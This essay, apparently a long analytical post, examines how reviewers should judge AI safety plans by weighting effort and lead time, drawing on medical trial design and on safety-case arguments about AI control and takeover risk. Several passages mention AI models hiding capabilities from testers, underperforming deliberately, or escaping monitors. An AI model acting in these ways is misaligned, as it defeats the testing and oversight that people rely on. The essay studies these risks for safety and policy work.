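A rough calculation supports his point about lower quality. AI 2040 predicts that if inspectors miss 1.5 percent of existing chips, a secret Chinese project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. If they missed 10 percent, the project would have six to seven times as many chips. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast. At that rate, the larger project might work two and a half times as fast and need a little over four years. That would be a serious loss, but the countries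 would still gain several years.

Greenblatt's claim is weaker if a whole part of the plan is missing. He names verification and transparency together, and the example of publishing research without controlling chips suggests that transparency alone could do harm. The claim also depends on when execution stops, because an agreement that collapsed early could leave both countries with more chips to race with than they had at the start.

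Zvi also quotes Tyler John, who is working on verification technology, as saying he still wants "more nimble plans". Zvi thinks Plan A has some, but not unlimited, room to recover from failures or change direction.

### Counting what has to go right

A plan can also fail without anyone being careless, because it depends on too many things. For example, if each of the eight conditions in Google's April 2025 safety plan has an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the plan has about a 43 percent chance of working.

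If the eight conditions are not independent but each still has a 90 percent chance of holding, the whole plan's chance of success can be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent. It is 90 percent if the conditions always hold or fail together. It drops to 20 percent if no two ever fail at once, because each condition then fails in a different 10 percent of cases, so the plan fails in 80 percent.

Some of Google's conditions probably hold or fail together. If AI improves steadily, Google is more likely to have time to work out countermeasures. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that circumstances guarantee all eight conditions, and that otherwise each has an independent 80 percent chance of holding. Each condition still has a 90 percent chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold is about 58 percent, up from 43 percent if they were fully independent. Other conditions may make each other less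 likely. Steady progress without frightening surprises gives Google's executives less reason to move computing power from profitable products to alignment research.

The number of conditions also depends on how finely a critic divides them. A critic who split each of Google's eight conditions in two, and still gave every part an independent 90 percent chance, would get about 19 percent for the same plan. To be consistent, the critic would have to raise each part to about 95 percent. A plan may also have few conditions because it is vague. Shah's suggestion that developers keep forecasting risks and working out how to address them has hardly any conditions, because it leaves the method open.

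A more informative question is what happens when a condition fails. If a plan has three steps, each with an independent 60 percent chance of working, it succeeds about 22 percent of the time when it needs all three and about 94 percent when any one is enough. Google's plan has some of this redundancy. For example, it aims both to prevent misalignment and to limit the harm from a misaligned model.

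Backups inside one company aren't independent if the same executives can neglect all of them. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that the company tries. If it does, each of three backups works 80 percent of the time, and if it doesn't, none works. Each backup still has a 60 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is about 74 percent, compared with 94 percent if they were independent. A reviewer who assumes full effort ignores the main reason the backups would fail together, and so may overestimate how much protection they give.

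### Hopes and forecasts in AI 2040

To judge whether likely non-compliance counts against a plan, a reader has to know which parts its authors want people to carry out. Richard Ngo, who helped criticise and improve Plan A while the team was writing it, thinks AI 2040 makes this hard. Zvi reports that Ngo calls it an optimistic forecast, in which readers can't easily distinguish what the authors are aiming for from what they included for realism.

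Ngo's main example is the handoff. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the AIs take charge in 2040. Ngo would prefer a far slower process, because most people couldn't understand such a change and consent to it in that time. The authors might have wanted this speed, thought nothing slower was politically possible, or chosen it to keep the story moving. Zvi says they would prefer a slower handoff too, and Astral Codex Ten says they chose the speed mainly for the story. But someone who read only the scenario could reasonably take the date as advice.

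The second possibility is the most awkward for a plan of this kind, because Plan A assumes that America will be wise. If it also leaves out better options because real voters would reject them, it allows for human weakness in some places but not others, and readers can't tell which. Ngo worries that this makes the better options look less feasible than they are. If people who are very worried about AI publish a scenario with superintelligence in about 2040, somebody who asks for 2060 looks extreme. He has a similar worry about the scenario's emphasis on a race with China, since governments that expect a race are more likely to start one.

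Thomas Larsen, another author, replied to the first complaint by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts of the scenario from the realistic ones. He said that people already think and talk about the race this way, especially in Washington, and that the scenario has to acknowledge it. Zvi agrees, and thinks most readers would have dismissed a scenario in which the two countries trusted each other.

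The supplement answers Ngo's complaint for people who read it, but Zvi expects most people who discuss Plan A not to read even the scenario, and to know the plan only from a few sentences about slowing down and making a deal with China. Ngo recommended removing all the dates after the agreement so that nobody would take 2040 as a target. Zvi thinks critics would then have complained that the plan had no dates. He is probably right, but that complaint would do less harm than a belief that worried experts want AIs in charge by 2040.

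*Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the narrative's advice and describes the narrative as halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty. Those two forms need different standards, because a story can include a government better than any real one, while the drafters of a treaty have to allow for governments that will try to get out of it.

### Conduct and politics

Plan A's inspections are meant to work without trust, but somebody still has to interpret the results. An inspector who finds a discrepancy in the number of chips has to decide whether it is a clerical error or a sign of a secret project. A regulator has to judge a company's argument that its AI is safe. The threat of losing data centres can deter a government from cheating deliberately, but it does little about an official who sincerely believes that an awkward result can be explained away.

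The plan acknowledges this danger. The failures it describes include regulators who defer too much to the companies they oversee, and officials who approve a weak safety argument because they want the project to succeed. Unlike Professor Procrastinate, who knows he hasn't written the review, such people may believe they are carrying out the plan.

The best-case assumption partly rules out these failures, because it grants that America is competent and candid. But the failures show how much a reviewer grants by assuming this. A government could have a wise president and excellent inspectors and still fail because a few people between them saw what they hoped to see.

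Friedman would address the political weaknesses by starting smaller. He proposes narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, an outside procedure for settling disputes, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. Plan A would become a possible but distant endpoint. He also supports crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular catastrophic capabilities, and keeping people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

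These steps suit governments that may stop halfway, since a hotline is useful even if no treaty follows. But a gradual approach needs time, and Friedman's plan has no obvious way to gain it. AI 2040 predicts superintelligence in 2030 if nobody acts. If that is right, governments might still be negotiating limited inspections when it arrives. Friedman's approach is easier to carry out than Plan A but may achieve too little, and which is better depends largely on how soon superintelligence arrives.

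### Starting from weak effort

Karnofsky prefers to think of a playbook instead of a plan. As he uses the word, a plan suits a goal, such as starting a company, that people will almost certainly miss unless several unlikely things happen. He thinks AI risk is different because there would be a meaningful chance of avoiding takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He says this chance is obviously not good enough.

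His playbook has four kinds of measure:

- alignment research
- standards for AI companies, with monitoring
- successful AI companies that are more careful than their competitors
- security against the theft of AI models

He chose measures that help roughly in proportion to how well they succeed, and that can help even if people badly neglect the others. For example, he imagines a voluntary safety standard that companies can easily game, and can abandon with no penalty except having to admit it. He still expects it to help, because companies that refuse to join will have worse reputations and more trouble hiring, and because governments may later turn the standard into law. Much of this has happened, including companies gaming and abandoning their commitments. He also thinks that even imperfect security would help a lot if it meant a thief needed months to steal a model.

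Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of takeover is 50 percent and that each of the four measures removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. Together they reduce it to about 33 percent. If people neglect one of them completely, the risk is about 36 percent, whereas a plan with four necessary steps would achieve nothing if people neglected one.

The calculation assumes that small efforts reduce the risk at all, and whether they do depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment needs a major scientific advance, slightly better standards and security may change almost nothing. Karnofsky acknowledges that many people think the baseline odds are so low that only something more like a plan gives any hope. The measures can also interfere with one another, as Lipsey and Lancaster would expect. Karnofsky sees a serious risk that if only careful companies follow a standard, careless ones may overtake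 them.

Shlegeris assumes even less effort from the developer. In *Ten people on the inside*, he imagines an AI company with ten employees who are really concerned about catastrophe from misaligned AI. The company talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take misalignment very seriously. The ten can do more or less what they want, as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. They might have 3 percent of the company's computing power. The company will reverse anything they do that makes other people's work harder.

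He finds it scarily plausible that the clear leader in AI could be a company like this. If several companies were roughly tied, he thinks it very likely that at least some would be. He worries that too much thinking about AI safety assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead. He also describes the other extreme, developers that want less than a 1 percent chance of their AIs escaping in the first year of use, and doubts that real developers will hold themselves to that standard.

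Shah, commenting on the essay, thought even this picture was too generous. In his experience, almost anything useful affects other people's work, because large companies are complicated and information moves through them badly. He guessed the ten would get about 0.3 percent of the computing power, and he saw no reason to assume they would be an especially capable group. Others replied that he was relying too heavily on his experience at Google, whose systems are more complicated than most.

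Their disagreement shows that a reviewer who assumes weak effort can also be wrong about how much effort there will be. A plan for ten employees with 3 percent of a company's computing power may fail if they get a tenth of that. Reviewers can't avoid this problem by assuming no effort, since no plan works if nobody does anything.

### Does a good plan give a company cover?

Some people would object to a plan like Plan C even if it were sound, because of how a company could use it. A chief executive could tell employees and regulators that experts think the company's safety plan would work, without mentioning that it works only if the company stops when the plan requires. The company's reputation improves immediately, while any losses from stopping come years later. Before then, the company can revise the plan, as four leading companies have done with their promises to pause.

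A good safety plan could be especially useful to a company that needs to hire people who worry about AI. Someone who would refuse to help a reckless company race might agree to help one that promises to use its lead for safety work. If the company then breaks that promise, the plan has sped up the race by attracting a talented person who would otherwise have stayed away.

How much this matters depends on what the company would do without the plan. Several companies build advanced AI with hardly any plan for keeping it under control, so the lack of one doesn't stop them. Karnofsky thinks most people working to advance AI either don't believe it puts humanity's existence at risk or don't care. A safety plan gives such people little cover, because they don't feel they need any. Cover matters more at a company like Anthropic, where many employees care about the risk and might object if they thought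 the plan was a pretence.

Replacing ambitious plans with modest ones wouldn't remove the problem. If reviewers judged a careless company only by what such a company could be expected to do, it could pass by letting ten employees make a few cheap improvements. The company would then escape a demanding standard because it wasn't going to meet it, which is the same objection that possibilists raise against actualism.

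The charge is strongest against plans that put the profitable steps first and the sacrifices later. Under Plan C, a company keeps improving its AI until the stopping point, and mostly decides for itself when that is. Until then, outsiders can't distinguish a company following the plan from one that is just racing. A plan that began with outside inspectors, or with a law that would force the company to stop, would provide much less cover for racing, because the company would have to give something up before it gained anything.

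Plan A's burdens come early in this way, but it can still give a company an excuse before anybody adopts it. A company could praise the plan, keep racing, and say it would gladly slow down if everyone else did. That may be true, and slowing down alone might only give the lead to someone less careful. But outsiders can at least check whether the company is helping to bring about the agreement, for example by supporting the necessary laws and letting inspectors try out their equipment in its data centres. If it does neither, its claim to be waiting for everyone else is much less credible.

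## How should a reviewer test a plan and report the verdict?

A chief executive can quote a favourable verdict on a safety plan and leave out its condition. That is harder when the reviewer gives two figures side by side, as family planning guides do for the contraceptive pill. *Key Points for Providers and Clients*, part of a handbook to which WHO refers readers, reports that about 3 in 1,000 women who take the combined pill without mistakes become pregnant in the first year, compared with about 70 in 1,000 who take it as people commonly do. CDC's *Combined Hormonal Contraceptives* gives the same typical-use rate, 7 in 100, for the pill, patch and vaginal ring as a group.

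Typical use includes missing a pill, according to Britain's NHS, so the gap between the two figures shows how much the pill's effectiveness depends on its user. A new pill that never failed when taken perfectly would prevent only about three of those 70 pregnancies. A contraceptive implant is more than 99 percent effective on both measures, because the user has nothing to remember.

Safety plans differ in the same way. If a training cluster has no physical connection to the internet, a careless engineer can't easily let a model out. If the plan relies on engineers to configure the connection correctly, one mistake may let the model out, and OpenAI made such a mistake in September 2026.

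### Whether a treatment can work and whether it does

In medicine, efficacy is how well a treatment works under ideal conditions, and effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary practice. Researchers who test efficacy choose patients carefully and check that those patients take the treatment, according to *Making trials matter*. Researchers who test effectiveness let doctors apply the treatment as flexibly as usual.

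In 1967, the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch worked out the consequences of this distinction. They thought most treatment trials were badly formulated because researchers hadn't decided whether they wanted to understand a treatment or choose one. They called a trial explanatory if it aims "at understanding" and pragmatic if it aims "at decision", in the words that *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* quotes.

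*Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* retells their example of a cancer treatment in which 30 days of chemotherapy prepare the patient for radiotherapy. Researchers want to compare it with radiotherapy alone. If they want to know whether the chemotherapy makes radiotherapy work better, they should make the comparison group wait, so that everybody starts radiotherapy on day 31. If they want to know which treatment to give, they should let the comparison group start radiotherapy at once, as patients would in real life.

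The same choice arises when a reviewer compares a safety plan that begins with a six-month pause to one that doesn't. The reviewer can assume that both companies have the same lead left when the main safety work begins, which shows whether the pause taught the first company anything useful. But a company choosing between the plans needs to know what would happen if it started either one today. If it skips the pause, it has six more months to use, so the pause is better only if it achieves more than the company would have done with that time.

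Schwartz and Lellouch also applied the distinction to patients who stop taking the treatment. Researchers may reasonably exclude these patients from the results of an explanatory trial, but should keep them in the results of a pragmatic trial, because patients in ordinary care stop too. Excluding patients can change a trial's conclusion. When a statistician put excluded patients back into the results of a trial of anturane, the drug's benefit was no longer statistically significant.

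Suppose a company adopts Plan C, races past the stopping point and loses control of its AI. The company didn't follow the plan, so its failure doesn't show that Plan C's method doesn't work. But a reviewer deciding whether to recommend Plan C to companies should count the failure against it, because others that adopt it may also race past the stopping point.

According to *Practicing outcome-based medical care using pragmatic care trials*, a treatment that fails under favourable conditions will also fail in practice, but success under those conditions doesn't carry over to other patients. Likewise, a safety plan that fails even with full effort and lead time will fail with less, but passing under those conditions doesn't show that it would work without them. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials* reports that medical researchers now see trials under favourable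 conditions and trials in ordinary practice as the ends of a continuum. Effort and lead time also vary by degree, so a reviewer may need to report more than two figures.

### Apples that nobody ate

People who evaluate public programmes separate theory failure, where staff carried out the programme and it still didn't work, from implementation failure, where they didn't carry it out properly. *Purposeful Program Theory* illustrates this with a policy of giving people an apple a day. If their health doesn't improve, apples may do nothing for health, or the apples may have been too small or unripe, or people may not have eaten them.

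An evaluator can't tell these apart by measuring health alone. In *Program theory*, Collins sets out one chain of events the evaluator could check: the apples arrive, people eat them, their vitamin C levels rise and their health improves. If the apples never arrive, implementation has failed. If they arrive but people leave them in the bowl, adherence has failed. If people eat them and their vitamin C levels don't rise, the theory was wrong.

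A reviewer can write the same kind of chain for Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*. The company audits the model, the audits find any misalignment, the company rewinds training and tries again, the warning signs stop, and the model is aligned. A company that skips the audits has failed to implement the plan. A company that sees the warning signs and releases the model anyway has failed to adhere to it. If the company does everything in the plan and the warning signs stop, but the model is still misaligned, the theory has failed.

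Writing the chain down in advance also makes a failure harder to explain away. Without that record, people can blame either the company for auditing too little or the method for being no good, depending on which one they want to defend.

But nobody has a test for alignment like the blood test for vitamin C. A company can check whether its staff ran the audits and whether the warning signs stopped. The audits were meant to establish whether the model is aligned, though, and the company may have no independent way to find that out until the model is powerful enough to do serious harm.

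### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The typical-use failure rate for the pill comes from counting pregnancies among many women. Nobody can test a safety plan at a thousand AI companies and count how often AI takes over, so any estimate of the plan's chance of success in practice is a forecast. Two careful reviewers could put that chance at 10 percent and 50 percent, and the outcome at a single company wouldn't show which of them was right.

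A failed AI safety plan may also be impossible to correct, whereas a doctor who finds that a drug fails in ordinary use can change the prescription. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power gradually improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, leaving nobody in a position to learn.

Schwartz and Lellouch thought researchers should normally do explanatory experiments on animals and limit human trials to pragmatic ones. An AI company's closest equivalent to a laboratory animal is a model too weak to cause a catastrophe. The company can study its method on such models repeatedly, but it then has to argue that the results hold for a model that could take over. That is harder than arguing from animals to patients, because a more capable model may be able to tell when researchers are testing it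 and hide what it can do.

Companies can still repeat parts of a plan. They can stage an escape to see whether the monitors catch it, check how often engineers set up tests wrongly, or time the shutdown of a training run. Their record on these steps gives a reviewer something like a typical-use rate for the implementation, but not for the theory. A report on a plan should therefore distinguish measured numbers from the reviewer's guesses.

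### A procedure

A reviewer could test a plan as follows:

1. Write down the effort and lead time that the plan assumes.
2. Judge the plan under those conditions.
3. Reduce the lead and the effort until the plan stops working.
4. Judge the plan under the likeliest conditions.
5. Ask whether adopting or publishing the plan would change the conditions.
6. Compare the plan with the alternatives, starting from the same conditions.

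When a plan doesn't state its assumptions, the reviewer has to supply them and say so, because a critic who disagrees with the verdict may only disagree with those assumptions. It also helps to describe the developer's effort as a list of actions, such as "the company stops training for four months and gives its safety team half of its computing power", because "the company is fully committed to safety" is too vague to check.

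The reviewer can estimate the lead a plan needs from the amount of research it requires. Effort has no single scale, so the reviewer has to test it by removing or weakening one part of the plan at a time. For Plan C, the company might stop two months late, spend only half as much on safety work as it promised, or use up the lead it meant to save for after the handoff. If the plan still works after any one of these failures, it can work at an ordinary company. If stopping two months late is enough to make the plan fail, stopping on time is the step that most needs an outside inspector.

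A reviewer should judge the plan under each possible set of conditions and weight the results by the probability of each set, because even the most likely set may be unlikely. If three sets have chances of 40, 35 and 25 percent, a reviewer who considers only the most likely one will have the wrong conditions 60 percent of the time.

A plan can also do good or harm by changing the conditions. Suppose a company adopts a worthless alignment method that requires a public six-month pause, and during the pause Congress passes a law that slows everyone down. The law makes the world safer even though the method doesn't work. Medicine faced a similar problem in eighteenth-century Paris, where Franz Mesmer claimed to heal people with "animal magnetism" and proposed comparing his patients with those of ordinary doctors. A royal commission instead used a blinded trial to test whether animal magnetism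 existed, and found no evidence that it did. Mesmer's patients might still have felt better because they believed in him.

Publishing a plan can have effects too, even if nobody adopts it. Legislators might copy its safeguards into a law. If the plan says the leader will pause at a certain point, a rival might speed up, expecting to overtake it there. These effects are hard to estimate, but a reviewer can at least say in which direction they probably go.

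### Two invented plans

Suppose Plan X is a long programme of research into how AI systems work inside, which the company must finish before it builds anything more capable. Plan Y relies on cheaper precautions, such as monitoring the AI and limiting what it can reach. Reviewers estimate the following chances, all of them invented:

| Condition | Chance of the condition | Plan X works | Plan Y works |
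|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort, long lead | 10 percent | 90 percent | 70 percent |
| Full effort, short lead | 30 percent | 40 percent | 50 percent |
| Weak effort, short lead | 60 percent | 10 percent | 30 percent |

A reviewer who granted full effort and a long lead would choose Plan X. Over all three conditions, though, the plans' chances of success are

Plan X: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.27

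Plan Y: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.40

Plan Y is better overall because it loses less when conditions get worse. The table also shows that a fully committed company that goes from a long lead to a short one loses 50 percentage points under Plan X but only 20 under Plan Y.

Somebody more optimistic about the best case might still prefer Plan X. Let p be the chance of full effort with a long lead, and keep the other two conditions in the ratio of one to two. Given that the best case is false, Plan X then works 20 percent of the time and Plan Y about 36.7 percent. So Plan X is better overall if

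0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.7p + 0.367(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 45 percent. Two reviewers who put p at 10 and 20 percent would disagree about the world but would both choose Plan Y, and needn't settle their disagreement first.

A company that knew which condition held before choosing a plan would use Plan X in the best case and Plan Y otherwise. It would succeed 42 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if it always used Plan Y. Waiting to find out is therefore not worthwhile if it would use up much of the lead.

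Now suppose that Plan X requires the company to give outside inspectors the power to stop its training runs, and that this would turn weak effort into full effort half the time. The chance of weak effort would fall from 60 to 30 percent, and Plan X's overall chance of success would rise from 27 to 36 percent. This is a real advantage, but Plan X still trails Plan Y. A fair comparison starts both plans from the same conditions and gives each the same chance to improve those conditions. A company that followed Plan Y could also invite the inspectors, in which case Plan Y would succeed 46 percent of the time.

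A reviewer might report that Plan X works 90 percent of the time for a fully committed company with a long lead, 10 percent of the time for a half-hearted one with a short lead, and 27 percent of the time overall if the best case has a one in ten chance. If the report includes the whole table, readers who would give the conditions different chances can work out their own verdict.

### Choosing research, and advising a company

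The conditional verdict is only a starting point for choosing what to research. Once researchers have several methods that could work, they should ask which improvement would help most overall. Making Plan X easy enough to carry out that it works 20 percent of the time under weak effort, rather than 10 percent, adds six percentage points to its overall chance of success, while perfecting it in the best case adds only one.

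A funder can support several projects at once and expect most of them to fail, so researchers need to show only that their project could plausibly help. They don't have to show that any company will use the result, but they should be able to describe a company that might.

A company that is sincerely willing to make a full effort can ignore the row for weak effort. Its adviser can too, after checking that the willingness will last. In the example, such a company has a 25 percent chance of a long lead and a 75 percent chance of a short one. At those odds, Plan X would succeed 52.5 percent of the time and Plan Y 55 percent. If the company thinks its chance of a long lead is above one third, it should choose Plan X instead.

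The adviser shouldn't start with a presumption in favour of either plan. *Attitudes in clinical trials* (Armitage, 1998) summarises Schwartz and Lellouch's view that when doctors have to choose between treatments, the error that matters is picking the worse one when the true difference exceeds a set amount. By that standard, a company shouldn't spend a month of its lead deciding between 52.5 and 55 percent, especially since both figures are guesses. It should spend the month if the true difference might be 20 points.

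### Campaigning and trusting

Campaigners can try to change the chances in the table. Suppose a campaign for a new law moves five percentage points of probability from weak effort with a short lead to full effort with a long one. This adds two points to the chance of success under Plan Y and four under Plan X. Campaigners need to know how much they can change the odds of a policy being adopted, which is different from how likely it is to be adopted now. Kokotajlo's estimate of 18 percent for Plan A is a good reason not to rely on that plan, but a campaign that raised the estimate to 20 percent could still be among the best uses of campaigners' time.

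Since campaigners want governments to restrict what other people do, they have to show that the policy would be better than what would happen without it, allowing for how governments would mishandle it. They should also tell their supporters how likely governments are to adopt it.

Someone deciding whether to trust a company, such as a job applicant or an investor, can't use the best-case assumption, because it takes for granted that the company will make a full effort, which is what they want to find out. The burden of proof is on the company, which has most of the evidence and benefits from being trusted.

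A company's safety policy is weak evidence, because the company may not follow it. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its tests, although xAI had promised in its policy to share test results. xAI's draft policy had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded these thresholds on hacking tests, and the final policy, published the month after the model's release, no longer included them.

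Stelling and colleagues think that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell how a company's practice compares with its policy. So a cautious job applicant could ask whether the company allows independent audits, and what happened the last time a safety rule cost it money.

### May a regulator presume good faith?

A regulator that licenses an AI developer decides on behalf of people who would suffer if the plan failed and who never agreed to the risk. That is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) would do this by having developers list the assumptions behind their safety claims and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For high-risk systems, they think development should stop unless the experts judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

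Presuming good faith has some merit, because regulators depend on developers for much of what they know. Barnett and Thiergart, for instance, think it may be feasible to track everything that makes new models more capable, especially if developers have to report it honestly. A regulator that believed nothing it was told would have to repeat every test itself, probably with fewer experts than the company has.

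But assuming good faith means assuming much less than full effort. A company can be honest with its regulator and still make mistakes, as Anthropic did when it set up its tests wrongly. A regulator can reasonably start by believing a developer about matters where a lie would be discovered before it did much harm. It shouldn't give the same trust to a promise to pause in two years, because even a sincere developer may break it.

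Unlike most reviewers, a regulator can also make the effort a condition of the licence. If the company plans to give its safety team half of its computing power, the licence can require it, and inspectors can check. The regulator can then count on as much effort as it can enforce. It can't guarantee lead time this way, because a licence doesn't bind foreign rivals.

In the example, a licence that reliably turned weak effort into full effort would leave a 10 percent chance of a long lead and a 90 percent chance of a short one. Plan X would then succeed 45 percent of the time and Plan Y 52 percent. Plan Y is better, but a regulator would be right to refuse both. Unlike an adviser, who only has to find the best plan available, a regulator also has to decide whether that plan is good enough, and a 48 percent chance of catastrophe is far too high for a licence.

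If a less careful developer abroad will build the same AI a few months later, refusing a licence may only change who causes the catastrophe. Barnett and Thiergart's proposed standard doesn't depend on what rivals would do. They think many of the assumptions behind current tests can't be justified yet, so in practice their standard might require a long halt. People who think governments can agree on a halt will see this as the right result, while those who expect rivals to ignore it will want the regulator to compare the risk of granting the licence with the risk of refusing it. The developer should have to prove the risk of refusal too, since every applicant has a reason to say that its rivals are worse.

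European law relies partly on documents that developers write themselves. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a safety framework that meets certain criteria. If regulators took the framework at face value, they would be assuming, without saying so, that the developer was fully trying.

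### What safety cases assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on. The inability argument is that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. The control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had those capabilities. The alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try to do harm.

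These arguments depend on the company's conduct to different degrees. A control argument needs continuing effort, because it fails if the company stops reading its monitors' alerts in a busy month. An inability argument needs effort mostly while the company is testing the model. If the model can't do anything dangerous, it won't become a threat just because staff neglect to watch it, although new tools or further training might make it more capable.

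Barnett and Thiergart list ten assumptions behind safety cases that rest on tests of capability. Three concern existing models:

- The testers have considered every way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous tasks they stand for.
- The testers have brought out everything the model can do.

The other seven concern models that don't exist yet. For these, developers look for early versions of a dangerous capability and plan to stop when they find them.

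Assuming the developer is fully trying helps with only some of these. A company that tries harder can test more often and keep better track of what goes into its models. But Barnett and Thiergart think nobody currently knows how to justify the claim that testers have found everything a model could do on its own, since it might deliberately underperform or use methods no human would think of. They are more hopeful about testing for misuse by people, because testers who know the field can anticipate what a human criminal would try.

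Granting a developer lead time helps even less than it may appear to. To stop in time, the developer needs a gap between the early sign of a dangerous capability and the capability itself. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can yet predict how large this gap is, or whether it exists. A company two years ahead of its rivals has time to train in small steps and test after each one. But if the sign and the capability appear together, the company will already have built the dangerous model when it sees the sign, however long its lead.

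Barnett and Thiergart would publish the list of assumptions unless doing so would be dangerous, for example by alerting criminals to a new method of attack. The ten assumptions they list are mostly about models and tests. A safety case that relies on control should also list what it assumes about the company, such as how many people will read the monitors' alerts and who can shut the system down overnight. A regulator can test those assumptions by setting off an alert without warning and timing the response.
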